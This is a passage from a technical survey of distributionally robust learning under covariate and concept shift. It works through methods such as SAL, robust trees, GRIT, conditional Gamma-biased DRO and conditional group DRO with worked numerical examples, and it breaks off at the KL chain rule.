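1. Draw the causal graph, including unrecorded variables, and mark every mechanism that may differ between sites.
2. List the recorded variables $M$ that these mechanisms affect.
3. For each subset of the remaining features, check whether the data determine the prediction from that subset under $do(M)$. A known algorithm does this.
4. Fit the predictors that pass, and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out training data.

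The number of subsets doubles with each added feature and reaches about a million at 20 features. If the mechanism that produces the label may change, the method drops $P(T)$ and uses only the label's effects. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the search returns only stable predictors and finds one of this form whenever one exists. The search also solves every problem that dropping features can solve. The method and its guarantees depend on the graph being correct.

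In their simulation of the aspirin example, ordinary least squares had a lower error than the surgery estimator near the training environments, but its error grew quickly as the test environment differed more from them. They also used real data on hourly bicycle rentals, predicting rentals in one season from data on the other three, with a graph they had guessed. The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of eight tests. They suggest that it tends to do better where least squares does badly, but in the test where least squares had its highest error, 47.7, the surgery estimator's error was higher, at 54.8. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria later used a sepsis model trained this way to try out their 2021 evaluation method.

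### Giving each feature its own cost of moving

When nobody can draw the graph, data from several environments may show which features are unstable. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, build an uncertainty set from the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of moving cases until one distribution turns into another. Unlike a likelihood ratio, it allows covariate values that never occurred in training. They charge

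$$c_w(x, x') = \sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j - x'_j)^2$$

for moving a case from $x$ to $x'$, and they don't let its label move. Because the label stays put while a feature moves, the tie between them can weaken or reverse. A high weight $w_j$ makes feature $j$ expensive to move. The smallest weight is always 1.

Stable Adversarial Learning (SAL) learns the weights together with the model. It alternates between two steps:

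1. With the weights fixed, move each training case in the direction that raises its loss most for the cost, and train the model on the moved cases.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the average loss across environments plus a multiple of the largest gap in loss between any two of them.

If moving a stable feature damages the model everywhere, its weight should rise. At the same radius, the resulting set lies inside the set in which every feature has weight 1, but features that keep weight 1 can still move as far. Liu and colleagues assume that the unstable features add nothing to the expected label once the stable ones are known. This assumption is stronger than necessary, and their own simulations violate it, because a feature made from the label plus noise carries extra information about the label.

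One of these simulations had five stable and five unstable features, with three environments for training and seven for testing. The unstable features had weaker ties to the label in the test environments. The comparison includes invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment.

| Method | Error, first training environment | Error, most distant test environment |
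|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.824 |
| Wasserstein DRO, equal costs | 0.282 | 1.165 |
| IRM | 0.287 | 0.504 |
| SAL | 0.324 | 0.458 |

Equal-cost DRO did worse than training without protection in this test. In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues found that as the radius grew, equal-cost DRO shrank the coefficients of both the stable and unstable features, while SAL mostly shrank the unstable feature's coefficient.

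The pattern was similar for house prices. Liu and colleagues trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on houses from six periods of about two decades each, from 1900 to 2015. SAL did slightly worse than IRM and equal-cost DRO in the first two periods, where the shift was slight, and better in the later four. On images of digits whose colour predicted the label in training and the opposite label in the test, SAL reached 57% accuracy, compared with 51% for IRM and 8.5% for ERM. SAL's accuracy was not much above guessing. A model that identified every digit correctly would have reached 80%, because a random fifth of the labels were wrong.

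Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, have the developer set the costs instead. Their concern is survey data, in which a new wording or interviewer can change people's answers to some questions more than others. A classification tree sends each case down a series of yes-or-no tests to a predicted label. They choose the tree that classifies the most cases correctly under the worst changes $\xi$ to the recorded values, subject to

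$$\sum_i \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,|\xi_{ij}| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the cost of changing feature $j$ of case $i$ by one unit. As in SAL, the labels stay fixed.

In the two-feature example, suppose there are 1,000 cases, and flipping $U$ in one case uses 1 unit of the budget while flipping $S$ uses 4. With a budget of zero, a tree that tests only $U$ gets 900 cases right, and it loses one for each unit of budget. A tree that tests only $S$ starts at 750 and loses one for every four units. Both get 700 right at a budget of 200, and above that the tree that tests $S$ is better.

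For integer features without known limits, the cost of a one-unit change can be set to $\gamma = \log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the probability that a recorded value will stay the same. The cost is 2.3 for a feature with $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.9 for one with $\rho = 0.6$. The budget for $n$ cases is $-n\log\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ gives no protection and smaller values give more. With $\lambda = 0.85$ and 1,000 cases, the budget allows about 70 one-unit changes to the first feature or 177 to the second.

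The worst changes for a given tree are easy to find. For each correctly classified case, one finds the change that produces a wrong label using the least budget, then makes these changes in increasing order of budget use until the budget runs out. An optimisation program finds a tree, adds that tree's worst case as a new constraint, and repeats until no constraint is violated. Justin and colleagues tested this on 12 public data sets with thousands of randomly altered test sets. Compared with an ordinary optimal tree, accuracy rose by up to 12.48% in the worst case and 4.85% on average, and moderately wrong values of $\rho$ made little difference.

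Without any shift, the robust trees lost 5 to 10 percentage points on average at the values of $\lambda$ that otherwise worked best. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the typical tree had no tests left and gave everyone the same prediction. The random changes in these experiments were unrelated to the label, so they weaken a feature's tie to the label but don't systematically reverse it the way a drop in $U$ to 30% does.

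### Learning from pairs that should get the same prediction

A developer may be able to show what should not matter, for example with two images of the same bird on land and on water. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, use such pairs to remove unstable directions from the features of a pretrained network before training a predictor on them. They assume that the feature space splits into a stable subspace and an unstable one at right angles to it, and that the distribution of the label given the stable part is the same everywhere. The steps are:

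1. Compute the difference $\delta_j$ between the features of the two members of each pair.
2. Form the matrix $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j \delta_j\delta_j^\top$ from all $k$ pairs, and find the $r$ directions in which the differences are largest.
3. Remove those directions from the features of every training case.
4. Train the predictor on what remains, and choose $r$ on validation data.

In the two-feature example, GRIT would use pairs that differ only in $U$ to remove $U$ and leave $S$. A common alternative, the consistency penalty, keeps all the features and penalises differences between a pair's two predictions. It also penalises directions in which the pairs differ only through noise, whereas GRIT ignores directions in which the differences are small.

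For a linear predictor with coefficients $w$ and the logistic loss, Bai and colleagues bound the deployment loss by a sum of three terms:

$$R_Q(w) \;\le\; R_P(w) \;+\; C(w) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,|w^\top\Delta|.$$

The first term is the training loss. $C(w)$ is the change in loss due to a new distribution of the stable features. In the third term, $\Delta$ is the shift in the unstable features for cases with the same stable features and label. Moving the features by $\Delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\Delta$, and the logistic loss can't change by more than the score does. If $w$ has no component in the unstable subspace, the third term is zero.

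Both features in the example take the values $+1$ and $-1$. The best logistic model in training has a coefficient of 2.20 on $U$ and a loss of 0.28. To match deployment, $U$ has to flip in at least 60% of cases, and each flip moves it by 2, so the third term is $0.6 \times 2 \times 2.20 = 2.64$. The bound is 2.91, and the actual deployment loss is 1.34. A model that uses only $S$ has a higher training loss of 0.56, but its third term is zero and its loss stays the same in deployment.

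Real pairs are noisy, so the estimated directions are slightly wrong. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and grows with the noise relative to the strength of the weakest unstable direction in the pairs. Removing too many directions discards useful information. If $r$ is too small, some unstable direction remains, and if the predictor uses it, its loss can be arbitrarily large in deployment.

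Bai and colleagues tested the method with eight training objectives on coloured digits and on birds pictured against land or water. Adding GRIT to ERM raised accuracy on the digits from 17.0% to 67.9%, while the consistency penalty reached 57.2%. On the birds, GRIT raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%. Training directly for the worst group, with group labels but no pairs, did better, at 79.8%, and adding GRIT raised this slightly to 81.9%.

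A third test used images of cars in which the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car during training. With 256 pairs that varied only the background, accuracy in the worst group rose from 20.4% to 56.7%. But when only the object's tie to the label changed, these pairs lowered accuracy from 76.0% under ERM to 68.4%, probably because the predictor relied less on the background and more on the object. Using 128 pairs that varied the background and 128 that varied the object gave 71.9% in the worst group. Validation data with group labels helped raise these figures, and the advantage of mixing the pairs was smaller when the validation data resembled the training data.

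### Shifts that the training environments never showed

SAL can learn that a feature is unstable only if its tie to the label differs between the training environments. If $U$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in every training hospital, comparing the hospitals gives no reason to distrust it. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out what this ignorance costs in a linear model:

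$$X = A + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta^{*\top}X + \xi.$$

The shift $A$ differs between environments, but $\beta^*$ and the noise distribution stay the same. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated through unrecorded causes, so both $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ can change with $A$. The training data determine $\beta^*$ only along directions in which $A$ varied. Along any other direction, an association between $X$ and $Y$ could be a real effect, which would persist after a shift, or the result of a common cause, which would not.

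Suppose that deployment shifts $X$ in such a direction with mean square size $\gamma'$. Let $b$ be the largest possible size of the unknown part of $\beta^*$, and $u$ the size of the model's own coefficients in the new directions. In the worst case the two point in opposite directions, which adds

$$\gamma'(b + u)^2$$

to the squared error. With $b = 1$ and $\gamma' = 4$, a model with $u = 0.5$ gains an error of 9, and a model with $u = 0$ gains 4. No model can guarantee less than 4, because the shift changes $Y$ by an amount that the training data don't determine. For large new shifts, the best model therefore ignores the new directions altogether. For small ones it uses them partly, because they still help to predict unshifted cases.

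Kostin and colleagues compared this model with others on gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from three others, and trained on normal cells and on cells with one of those three genes switched off. When the same gene was off in the test, methods such as anchor regression, which guard against stronger versions of the training shifts, did best. Once a third of the test cells had a different gene off, those methods did worse than ordinary least squares. The model that allowed for unseen directions did better than both, and its advantage grew with the share of such cells. However, this model needs a limit on the size of $\beta^*$, and the theory covers only linear models.

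### The price when the feature turns out to be stable

In the two-feature example, dropping $U$ raises accuracy by 45 points if its agreement with the label falls to 30%, and lowers accuracy by 15 points if the agreement stays at 90%. If these are the only two possibilities, dropping $U$ raises expected accuracy when the probability of the shift is above 25%. A smaller shift may not justify dropping $U$, because $U$ remains more accurate than the other feature until its agreement falls below 75%. With this example's uncertainty set, DRO therefore keeps $U$ if the limit on the likelihood ratio is below 2.5.

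A small labelled sample from deployment can often show whether $U$'s tie to the label has changed. Among 20 labelled cases, $U$ would agree with about 18 labels if nothing had changed and about 6 after the shift. Unlabelled cases can also help if $S$ is still right 75% of the time and the features are still independent given the label. If the two features agree in 40% of a large deployment sample, the rate $u$ at which $U$ agrees with the label solves $0.75u + 0.25(1-u) = 0.40$, so $u = 0.3$.

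## Training when the label changes for the same covariates

Sometimes an unrecorded factor changes how labels are distributed for the same covariates. A hospital may start to admit more patients with an undiagnosed condition, or new annotators may judge the same chatbot answers differently. Dropping features doesn't help in such cases, because no recorded feature causes the shift. The developer can still assume a limit on how far the label distribution may shift at each value of the covariates, and train for the worst case within that limit.

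### Limiting the effect of an unrecorded variable

Duchi and colleagues extend marginal DRO to a variable $C$ that the data don't contain, such as income in the prediction of reoffending. Membership of a subpopulation may now depend on both $X$ and $C$, so $P(Y \mid X)$ can change too. To keep this change within bounds, they assume that the data are at most $\delta$-confounded, which means that

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid X, C] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid X]\,\big| \le \delta$$

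with probability 1. Knowing $C$ would change the expected loss at any $x$ by at most $\delta$.

The constant $\delta$ is in units of loss, and how large it must be depends on the model. In the earlier example of an unrecorded condition, a model that predicts 0.30 has an expected squared error of 0.21 overall and 0.33 among patients with the condition, so $\delta = 0.12$ is enough for that model. To cover every prediction between 0 and 1, $\delta$ must be at least 0.30.

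Under this assumption, the worst case is at least the marginal DRO figure and at most that figure plus $\delta$. Adding $\delta$ gives a valid bound for any model, but adding the same constant to every model's score cannot change which model is best. Duchi and colleagues therefore change the weights that training can put on cases. In their marginal method, two cases with similar covariates must have similar weights. In the extension, each weight has a second part that may depend on $C$, within a limit set by $\delta$. At $p = 2$ the penalty for moving loss between cases becomes

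$$\frac{1}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(L\,\|X_i - X_j\| + 2\delta\big)\,B_{ij}.$$

The only new term is $2\delta$, the largest possible difference between the second parts of two weights. Moving loss between two cases with identical covariates previously carried no penalty, but now it does. In the earlier example with losses of 0 and 2, the result for identical covariates was 1. At $\delta/\epsilon = 0.4$ it rises to 1.32, because the best amount to move falls from 1 to 0.56. Above $\delta/\epsilon = 0.71$ the best amount to move is 0 and the result is 1.41, the same as for joint DRO. The method is therefore marginal DRO at $\delta = 0$ and becomes joint DRO as $\delta$ grows without limit.

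Duchi and colleagues tested the extension on a version of their regression with a noisy majority and a quiet minority. They replaced the noise with an unrecorded variable that moved the majority's outcomes up or down by as much as 1. They trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ with several values of $\delta$, then fixed the unrecorded variable at one value at a time and measured the loss on the worst 5% of the population by covariates. Assuming a larger $\delta$ helped more when the true confounding was stronger, although the pattern was only approximate. ERM and joint DRO both did worse than the models that allowed for some confounding. A developer would not know the true amount of confounding, and ordinary training data do not reveal it.

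### Sampling bias among people with the same covariates

Sahoo and colleagues put the limit on probabilities instead of losses. They imagine that the training data come from the deployment population $Q$ through a selection step, in which $S = 1$ for the people who enter the data. Under conditional $\Gamma$-biased sampling,

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x, Y=y)}{\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

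for every $x$ and $y$. Selection may depend on the covariates in any way. Among people with the same covariates, the outcome may raise or lower the chance of selection by a factor of at most $\Gamma$.

By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of the outcome is the inverse of this fraction:

$$\frac{dQ(y \mid x)}{dP(y \mid x)} = \frac{\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x)}{\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x, Y=y)},$$

so it too lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$. Suppose that 5% of people of a certain age, education and income answer a survey, but 7.5% of those with depression do. Depression is then 1.5 times as common among respondents as among everyone with those covariates. If 30% of the respondents have it, the true figure is 20%.

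Conversely, any $Q$ with a ratio inside these limits could have produced the training data through some selection of this kind, as long as there is a fixed bound on how many times more common any covariate value is in training than in deployment. But no finite $\Gamma$ covers a group that never enters the data, such as people too ill to answer a survey.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev loss

Fix a covariate value $x$ and a prediction, and let $\ell$ be the loss for each possible outcome. The worst case gives the largest weight, $\Gamma$, to the outcomes with the highest losses and the smallest weight, $1/\Gamma$, to the others. If $s$ is the share of outcomes with the larger weight, the weights average 1 when

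$$\Gamma s + \frac{1-s}{\Gamma} = 1, \quad\text{which gives}\quad s = \frac{1}{\Gamma+1}.$$

At $\Gamma = 1.5$, the worst 40% of outcomes count for 60% of the total. At $\Gamma = 4$, the worst 20% count for 80%. (The equation printed in the draft of June 2026 has the two shares the wrong way round, but the quantile that Sahoo and colleagues go on to use is correct.)

Every outcome has a weight of at least $1/\Gamma$, and the worst share $s$ has an extra $\Gamma - 1/\Gamma$. The worst expected loss at $x$ is therefore a weighted average of the ordinary expected loss and a CVaR:

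$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(\Gamma+1)}(\ell \mid x).$$

Replacing the CVaR with its dual formula introduces a threshold, which may differ from one $x$ to the next. Write it as $\eta(x)$, although Sahoo and colleagues call it $\alpha(x)$. The quantity to average over the training data is then the Rockafellar–Uryasev loss,

$$\ell_\Gamma = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\ell + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\,\eta(x) + \Big(\Gamma - \frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\,(\ell - \eta(x))_+,$$

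which training minimises over the model and the function $\eta$ together. If $\ell$ is convex in the prediction, $\ell_\Gamma$ is convex in the prediction and the threshold. At $\Gamma = 1$ it is the ordinary loss.

For example, the losses at one $x$ could be 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, the five equally likely values used earlier to explain CVaR. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, the losses 6 and 8 have weight 1.5 and the others have weight 2/3, so the average rises from 4 to 5. With a threshold of 6, the five values of the loss function $\ell_\Gamma$ are 2.67, 3.33, 4, 6 and 9, which also average 5.

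In practice, Sahoo and colleagues train two neural networks at once, both with the covariates as input. One outputs the prediction $h(x)$ and the other the threshold $\eta(x)$. The best threshold is the value that the loss exceeds for a share $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of outcomes at $x$. Replacing the second network with a single number gives joint DRO with the same limits on the ratio, which they call the unconditional version.

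The objective is a plain average over cases, so one label per case is enough and, unlike marginal DRO, this method doesn't need an estimate of the average loss at each $x$. The threshold network still has to generalise across cases. If it could fit every training case separately, it would set each threshold equal to that case's own loss, and $\ell_\Gamma$ would reduce to $\ell$, which gives ERM again. A threshold network that is too rigid leads to joint DRO instead. A prediction network that memorises its training labels is also a problem, because reweighting has no effect when all the losses are zero. Sahoo and colleagues stop training when $\ell_\Gamma$ on held-out data is lowest.

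They also prove that, when the best robust prediction is smooth, the method needs about as much data as ordinary nonparametric regression. If that prediction has $p$ derivatives and there are $d$ covariates, the error shrinks at the rate $(\log n / n)^{p/(2p+d)}$, which is the usual rate apart from the logarithm. The proof covers polynomials and splines, not the neural networks they used in their experiments, and it assumes a strongly convex loss such as squared error.

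The method is sensitive to bad data because it gives extra weight to cases with large losses. A wrong label with a large loss can count up to $\Gamma^2$ times as much as a correct one with a small loss, which is 16 times at $\Gamma = 4$. Methods for corrupted data sets usually give less weight to cases with large losses, so that a few wrong labels don't dominate. A developer who suspects both sampling bias and recording errors has to decide which is more likely to have caused the large losses.

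### Two groups that differ only in scale

A small example by Sahoo and colleagues shows how the conditional and unconditional versions differ. Three quarters of cases have $X = 1$ and the rest have $X = 0$. The outcome is $y_x$ with probability 2/3 and $-y_x$ with probability 1/3, where $y_0 = 4$ and $y_1 = 10$. With squared error, ERM predicts the mean, $y_x/3$. The two groups' outcome distributions differ only in scale, so a sensible hedge would shrink both predictions by the same proportion.

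When the prediction is positive, the negative outcome has the larger loss, so conditional DRO raises its worst-case probability from 1/3 to $\Gamma/3$. For $\Gamma$ up to 1.5, the best prediction is the mean under this worst case, $(1 - 2\Gamma/3)\,y_x$.

| | ERM | Conditional, $\Gamma = 1.2$ | Unconditional, $\Gamma = 1.2$ | Conditional, $\Gamma = 1.5$ | Unconditional, $\Gamma = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
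| $X = 0$ | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| $X = 1$ | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.42 | 0 | 1.00 |

The unconditional version leaves the prediction for $X = 0$ unchanged and lowers the other one. Above $\Gamma \approx 1.43$, the order of the two predictions reverses, so the group with the higher mean gets the lower prediction.

Errors are larger at $X = 1$ whichever outcome occurs, so a joint worst case makes both outcomes at $X = 0$ as rare as the limits allow. At $\Gamma = 1.5$, each becomes two thirds as common, but their ratio stays two to one, so the best prediction for that group stays at 1.33. Cases with $X = 1$ rise from 75% to 83% of the population, and the negative outcome becomes more common among them. Training a flexible model for the change in group sizes gains nothing, because the model already makes a separate prediction for each group.

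The reversal affects average error less than it might seem to, though. If the outcomes shift as far as $\Gamma = 1.5$ allows in both groups and the group sizes stay the same, the mean squared errors are as follows.

| Method | No shift | Worst conditional shift |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.2 | 87.8 |
| Unconditional, $\Gamma = 1.5$ | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| Conditional, $\Gamma = 1.34$ | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| Conditional, $\Gamma = 1.5$ | 79.0 | 79.0 |

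When the two versions perform equally well without a shift, the conditional version gains only 0.3 over the unconditional one, because the group with large errors dominates the average. The difference matters more to people with $X = 0$, whom the unconditional version does not protect at all.

In a simulation with a continuous covariate $x$ between 0 and 10, unconditional DRO gave almost no protection. Below 6, the outcomes formed two bands, with only 20% of cases in the upper band. Above 6, the outcome was close to 10 or −10 with equal probability, so every prediction had a large error. Conditional DRO moved its predictions towards the rarer band below 6 and left them alone above 6, where the ordinary prediction was already the best compromise between the two outcomes. Unconditional DRO barely changed the ordinary predictions anywhere, because its worst case mostly added cases from above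 6. In a second simulation, where the spread of losses was similar at every $x$, the two versions behaved alike, because a single threshold is then almost as good as a threshold for each $x$.

### Flexible and restricted models

The conditional worst case over the whole population is the worst expected loss at each $x$, averaged over the deployment distribution of $X$. If the model can make any prediction at any $x$, training can minimise the worst expected loss at each $x$ separately. The result is the best robust model for every deployment distribution of the covariates that contains no values absent from training, so the developer doesn't need to know which one will occur.

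A restricted model has to trade off errors at different covariate values, and the best trade-off depends on how common each value is. Suppose the model in the two-group example with $\Gamma = 1.2$ must make the same prediction for everyone. The best robust prediction is 1.7 with the training mix of 75% and 25%, but 1.1 if the proportions are reversed in deployment.

For a linear model or a small decision tree, Sahoo and colleagues therefore multiply $\ell_\Gamma$ by the likelihood ratio of the covariates, $dQ_X/dP_X$. This requires unlabelled data from deployment or census figures for the population. The threshold network must be flexible even if the model is linear, because the quantiles of the model's losses may not be linear in the covariates.

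### Length of stay in intensive care

Sahoo and colleagues first tested the method on 19,571 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital. They predicted the length of stay in days from 20 measurements and demographic variables recorded in the first 24 hours, and kept only stays of up to 10 days. The training set had 7,045 patients, the validation set 4,697 and the test set 7,829.

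To create sampling bias, they resampled the training and validation sets in two ways, one favouring common lengths of stay and the other strongly favouring rare ones. The original data served as the deployment population. They compared conditional DRO with unconditional DRO, an ordinary neural network and boosted decision trees, and measured squared error on both the original and the biased distribution.

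As $\Gamma$ rose, conditional DRO did worse on the biased distribution and better on the original one. The unconditional version changed little on the biased distribution and improved only modestly on the original. For $\Gamma = 2$, 4, 8 and 16, its errors on both distributions were close to those of ordinary training. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that it put its extra weight on patients whose length of stay no model could predict, as it did in the simulation.

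These values of $\Gamma$ are large. At $\Gamma = 16$, the worst 6% of outcomes at each $x$ make up 94% of the worst-case distribution, so the model is trained for a nearly complete change in the outcomes. The resampling in the test depended only on the length of stay, so it produced label shift, whereas the uncertainty set allows much less regular changes. A method designed for label shift might have done better, but the comparison did not include one.

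### Predicting mental health from an online survey

The second study uses a naturally occurring shift between two surveys. The Household Pulse Survey is an online survey by the US Census Bureau with a response rate of 2% to 10%. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) is a telephone survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a response rate of 44%. Earlier research found that models trained on the online survey overestimate how common anxiety and depression are, possibly because its respondents differ psychologically from other people with the same demographics.

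Sahoo and colleagues trained on the 2021 online survey and tested on 423,807 responses to the 2021 telephone survey. They split the 1,121,213 online responses into 403,636 for training, 269,091 for validation and 448,486 for a second test set. The 44 covariates include age, education, income and household size, along with facts about the respondent's state. The label is the PHQ-4 score, which runs from 0 to 12 and is based on four questions about anxiety and depression.

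They fitted linear models and neural networks using ordinary training, unconditional DRO, conditional DRO, and conditional DRO with covariate weights. To estimate the weights, they trained a decision tree to tell the two surveys apart by age, gender, education, income and race. They used boosted decision trees as another baseline.

As $\Gamma$ grew, every robust method's error on the online survey rose, while its error on the telephone survey fell at first and then rose once $\Gamma$ became too large. Among linear models, conditional DRO with weights had a lower telephone error than the unconditional version at every $\Gamma$. Leaving out the weights made conditional DRO slightly worse, but it still beat the unconditional version. Among neural networks, weighted and unweighted conditional DRO performed about equally well, as the theory predicts for a flexible model, and both beat the unconditional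 version at every $\Gamma$. The boosted trees performed like models trained in the ordinary way.

However, the choice of loss may explain part of the improvement. The models predict the logarithm $h$ of the average score, and the loss is $e^h - hY$. At $h = 0$, which is a predicted average of 1, the loss is the same for every outcome, so a shift in the outcomes cannot raise it. If the prediction is above 1, low scores have the highest losses, and training lowers the prediction. If it is below 1, high scores have the highest losses, and training raises it. So the hedge always moves predictions towards 1, whatever the direction of the real bias. The online survey was known to exaggerate, so this was the right direction for groups with an average above 1. Had the survey understated their symptoms, the same training would have moved their predictions further from the truth. (The full Poisson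 loss also contains $\log Y!$. Ordinary training can ignore this term because the model cannot affect it, but here it would change which outcomes count as worst.)

The 2021 telephone survey didn't include the PHQ-4, so Sahoo and colleagues estimated each respondent's score from a different measure of anxiety and depression. They learned the conversion from 2018 responses in Guam, Oregon, Tennessee and Ohio, where the survey had included both. If the relation between the two measures changed during the pandemic or differs elsewhere, some of the apparent shift between the surveys is measurement error.

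### A limit at every covariate value or on average

$\Gamma$ limits the shift at every covariate value separately. If one group has a large shift, $\Gamma$ must therefore be large for every group, including those whose outcomes are stable. An alternative is to limit the average shift. Sahoo and colleagues mention a method of this kind by Jin and co-authors (2022), which bounds hidden confounding on average when estimating treatment effects.

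Averaging over the covariates has its own drawback, as the two-group example shows. Suppose first that the probability of the negative outcome can rise by at most 12 percentage points in each group. The best robust predictions are then 0.37 for $X = 0$ and 0.93 for $X = 1$, each 28% of the ordinary prediction.

Suppose that only the root mean square of the two increases, weighted by group size, must stay within 12 points. In the worst case, the increase is larger where errors are larger, at about 13.3 points for $X = 1$ and 6.5 points for $X = 0$. The best predictions become 0.81 for $X = 0$ and 0.67 for $X = 1$, so the order reverses again even though the group sizes are fixed and only the labels may shift. Because the groups share one limit, the best predictions also depend on how common each group is, so training even a flexible model requires the deployment distribution of the covariates.

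Limiting the average shift makes sense if the developer expects a large shift in a few unknown groups and little elsewhere. Limiting the shift at every covariate value is better if each group should have the same protection.

### Mixtures of several sources

With labelled data from several hospitals, a developer can build the uncertainty set from differences that have already occurred and avoid choosing a $\Gamma$. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, assume labelled data from $L$ sources and unlabelled covariates from the deployment site. Their set keeps the covariate distribution of the deployment site and lets the outcomes follow any mixture of the sources:

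$$Q(Y \mid X) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \gamma_l\, P^{(l)}(Y \mid X), \qquad \gamma_l \ge 0, \quad \sum_l \gamma_l = 1.$$

Ordinary group DRO mixes the sources' joint distributions, so its worst case may have a mix of patients unlike the one at the deployment site. If all the sites have the same covariate distribution, this gives the same set of distributions as fixing the deployment site's covariate distribution and mixing only the sources' distributions of the label given the covariates.

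The expected loss is linear in the weights $\gamma_l$, so for a fixed model its maximum occurs when all the weight is on one source. The worst-case loss is therefore the largest of $L$ expected losses, one for each source, computed as if the deployment site had its own patients and that source's outcomes.

The weights are the same for every patient, so this set is much smaller than one that allows a separate shift at each $x$. Suppose there are two types of patient. Type 1 has a 10% risk in hospital A and a 30% risk in hospital B, and type 2 has the reverse. If each type could shift separately between these values, the best robust prediction with the cross-entropy loss would be 30% for both, because the loss is highest where the outcome is least certain. Under the mixture set, type 1's risk can rise only as much as type 2's falls. If the deployment site has equal numbers of each type, the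 best robust prediction is 20% for both.

If 80% of them are type 1, the worst case puts all its weight on hospital B, and the best predictions are B's own 30% and 10%. The method can therefore copy the source whose outcomes are hardest to predict, even if another source is more like the deployment site.

To fit a logistic model in this way, one needs the average over the deployment patients of each covariate times the outcome probability in source $l$. No data set contains deployment patients with source outcomes, so Guo and colleagues estimate this quantity in two steps:

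1. Train a classifier on each source, apply it to the deployment covariates, and average its predicted probabilities times the covariates.
2. Measure the classifier's errors on the source data, weight them by how common each kind of patient is at the deployment site relative to the source, and use the result to correct the first average.

After this correction, the classifier's error matters only when multiplied by the error of the weights. If each error shrinks at the rate $n^{-0.3}$, their product shrinks at the rate $n^{-0.6}$, faster than the ordinary sampling error of $n^{-0.5}$. The Mirror Prox algorithm then adjusts the model to lower the loss and the weights $\gamma_l$ to raise it. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the original point. This reduces oscillation between the model and $\gamma_l$.

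Guo and colleagues prove that the error in the model's coefficients shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest source and $d$ is the number of covariates. This result assumes far more unlabelled deployment data than labelled data. The usual confidence intervals can fail when the sources are very similar, because small changes in the data then cause large changes in the weights. They can also fail when one source receives all the weight, because the solution then lies on the boundary of the allowed set. Guo and colleagues therefore generate several hundred plausible sets of weights, compute an interval for each and combine the intervals into one.

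In a numerical example with two sources, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO and ERM at every mix of the sources in the training data. ERM's results depended strongly on this mix. The comparison used the same worst case that conditional group DRO trains for, so it provides little evidence about performance at a deployment site whose outcomes don't follow any mixture of the sources. If every source overstates a risk in the same way, as a set of online surveys might, the uncertainty set contains no distribution that corrects the error.

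### Choosing a treatment when its effects may change

The same ideas apply when the model recommends actions. A policy assigns a treatment to each patient, and the goal of policy learning is to find the policy with the best average outcome. Under concept drift, the outcome of a treatment may shift for patients with the same covariates. A robust policy maximises the worst average outcome over the allowed shifts.

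If the policy can assign treatments in any way, the treatment can again be chosen separately for each covariate value $x$. The robust policy picks the treatment with the highest mean outcome at $x$ after as much probability as $\Gamma$ allows has been moved to each treatment's worst outcomes. Suppose that, for a certain kind of patient, treatment A always adds 5 years of life, while treatment B adds 10 years or 1 year with equal probability. B has the higher ordinary mean, at 5.5 years. At $\Gamma = 1.5$, the chance of the bad outcome under B can rise to two thirds, which lowers its mean to 4 years, so the robust policy chooses A. It makes the same choice for any $\Gamma$ above 1.125.

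Hedging never changes the choice when the outcome is simply success or failure and the same $\Gamma$ applies to both treatments. The worst-case chance of success rises with the ordinary chance, so the treatment that was better before is still at least as good. The choice can change if the developer trusts one treatment's results more than the other's. Suppose a new drug works for 70% of patients and an old one for 65%. With $\Gamma = 1.2$ for the new drug and no shift for the old one, the new drug's worst case is 64%, so the robust policy chooses the old one.

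As with test orders, doctors may have chosen treatments for reasons that the records don't show, so treated and untreated patients may differ even if nothing changes in deployment. Kallus and Zhou addressed this problem in 2021. Sahoo and colleagues distinguish it from their own, in which the training data as a whole differ from the deployment population. A hospital that learns a treatment policy from old records and applies it to new patients may face both problems, and would then need a separate limit on each.

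## Letting both parts move, and deciding how far

A new hospital often has different patients and different outcomes among similar patients. To guard against both, a developer can limit how far the whole joint distribution may shift, or set separate limits for the covariates and for the label given the covariates. The protection depends on the size of these limits, which the developer cannot determine from the training data alone.

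### One budget or two

The likelihood ratio of a case is the ratio for its covariates times the ratio for its label given the covariates. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and averaging over the deployment distribution $Q$ gives the chain rule for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

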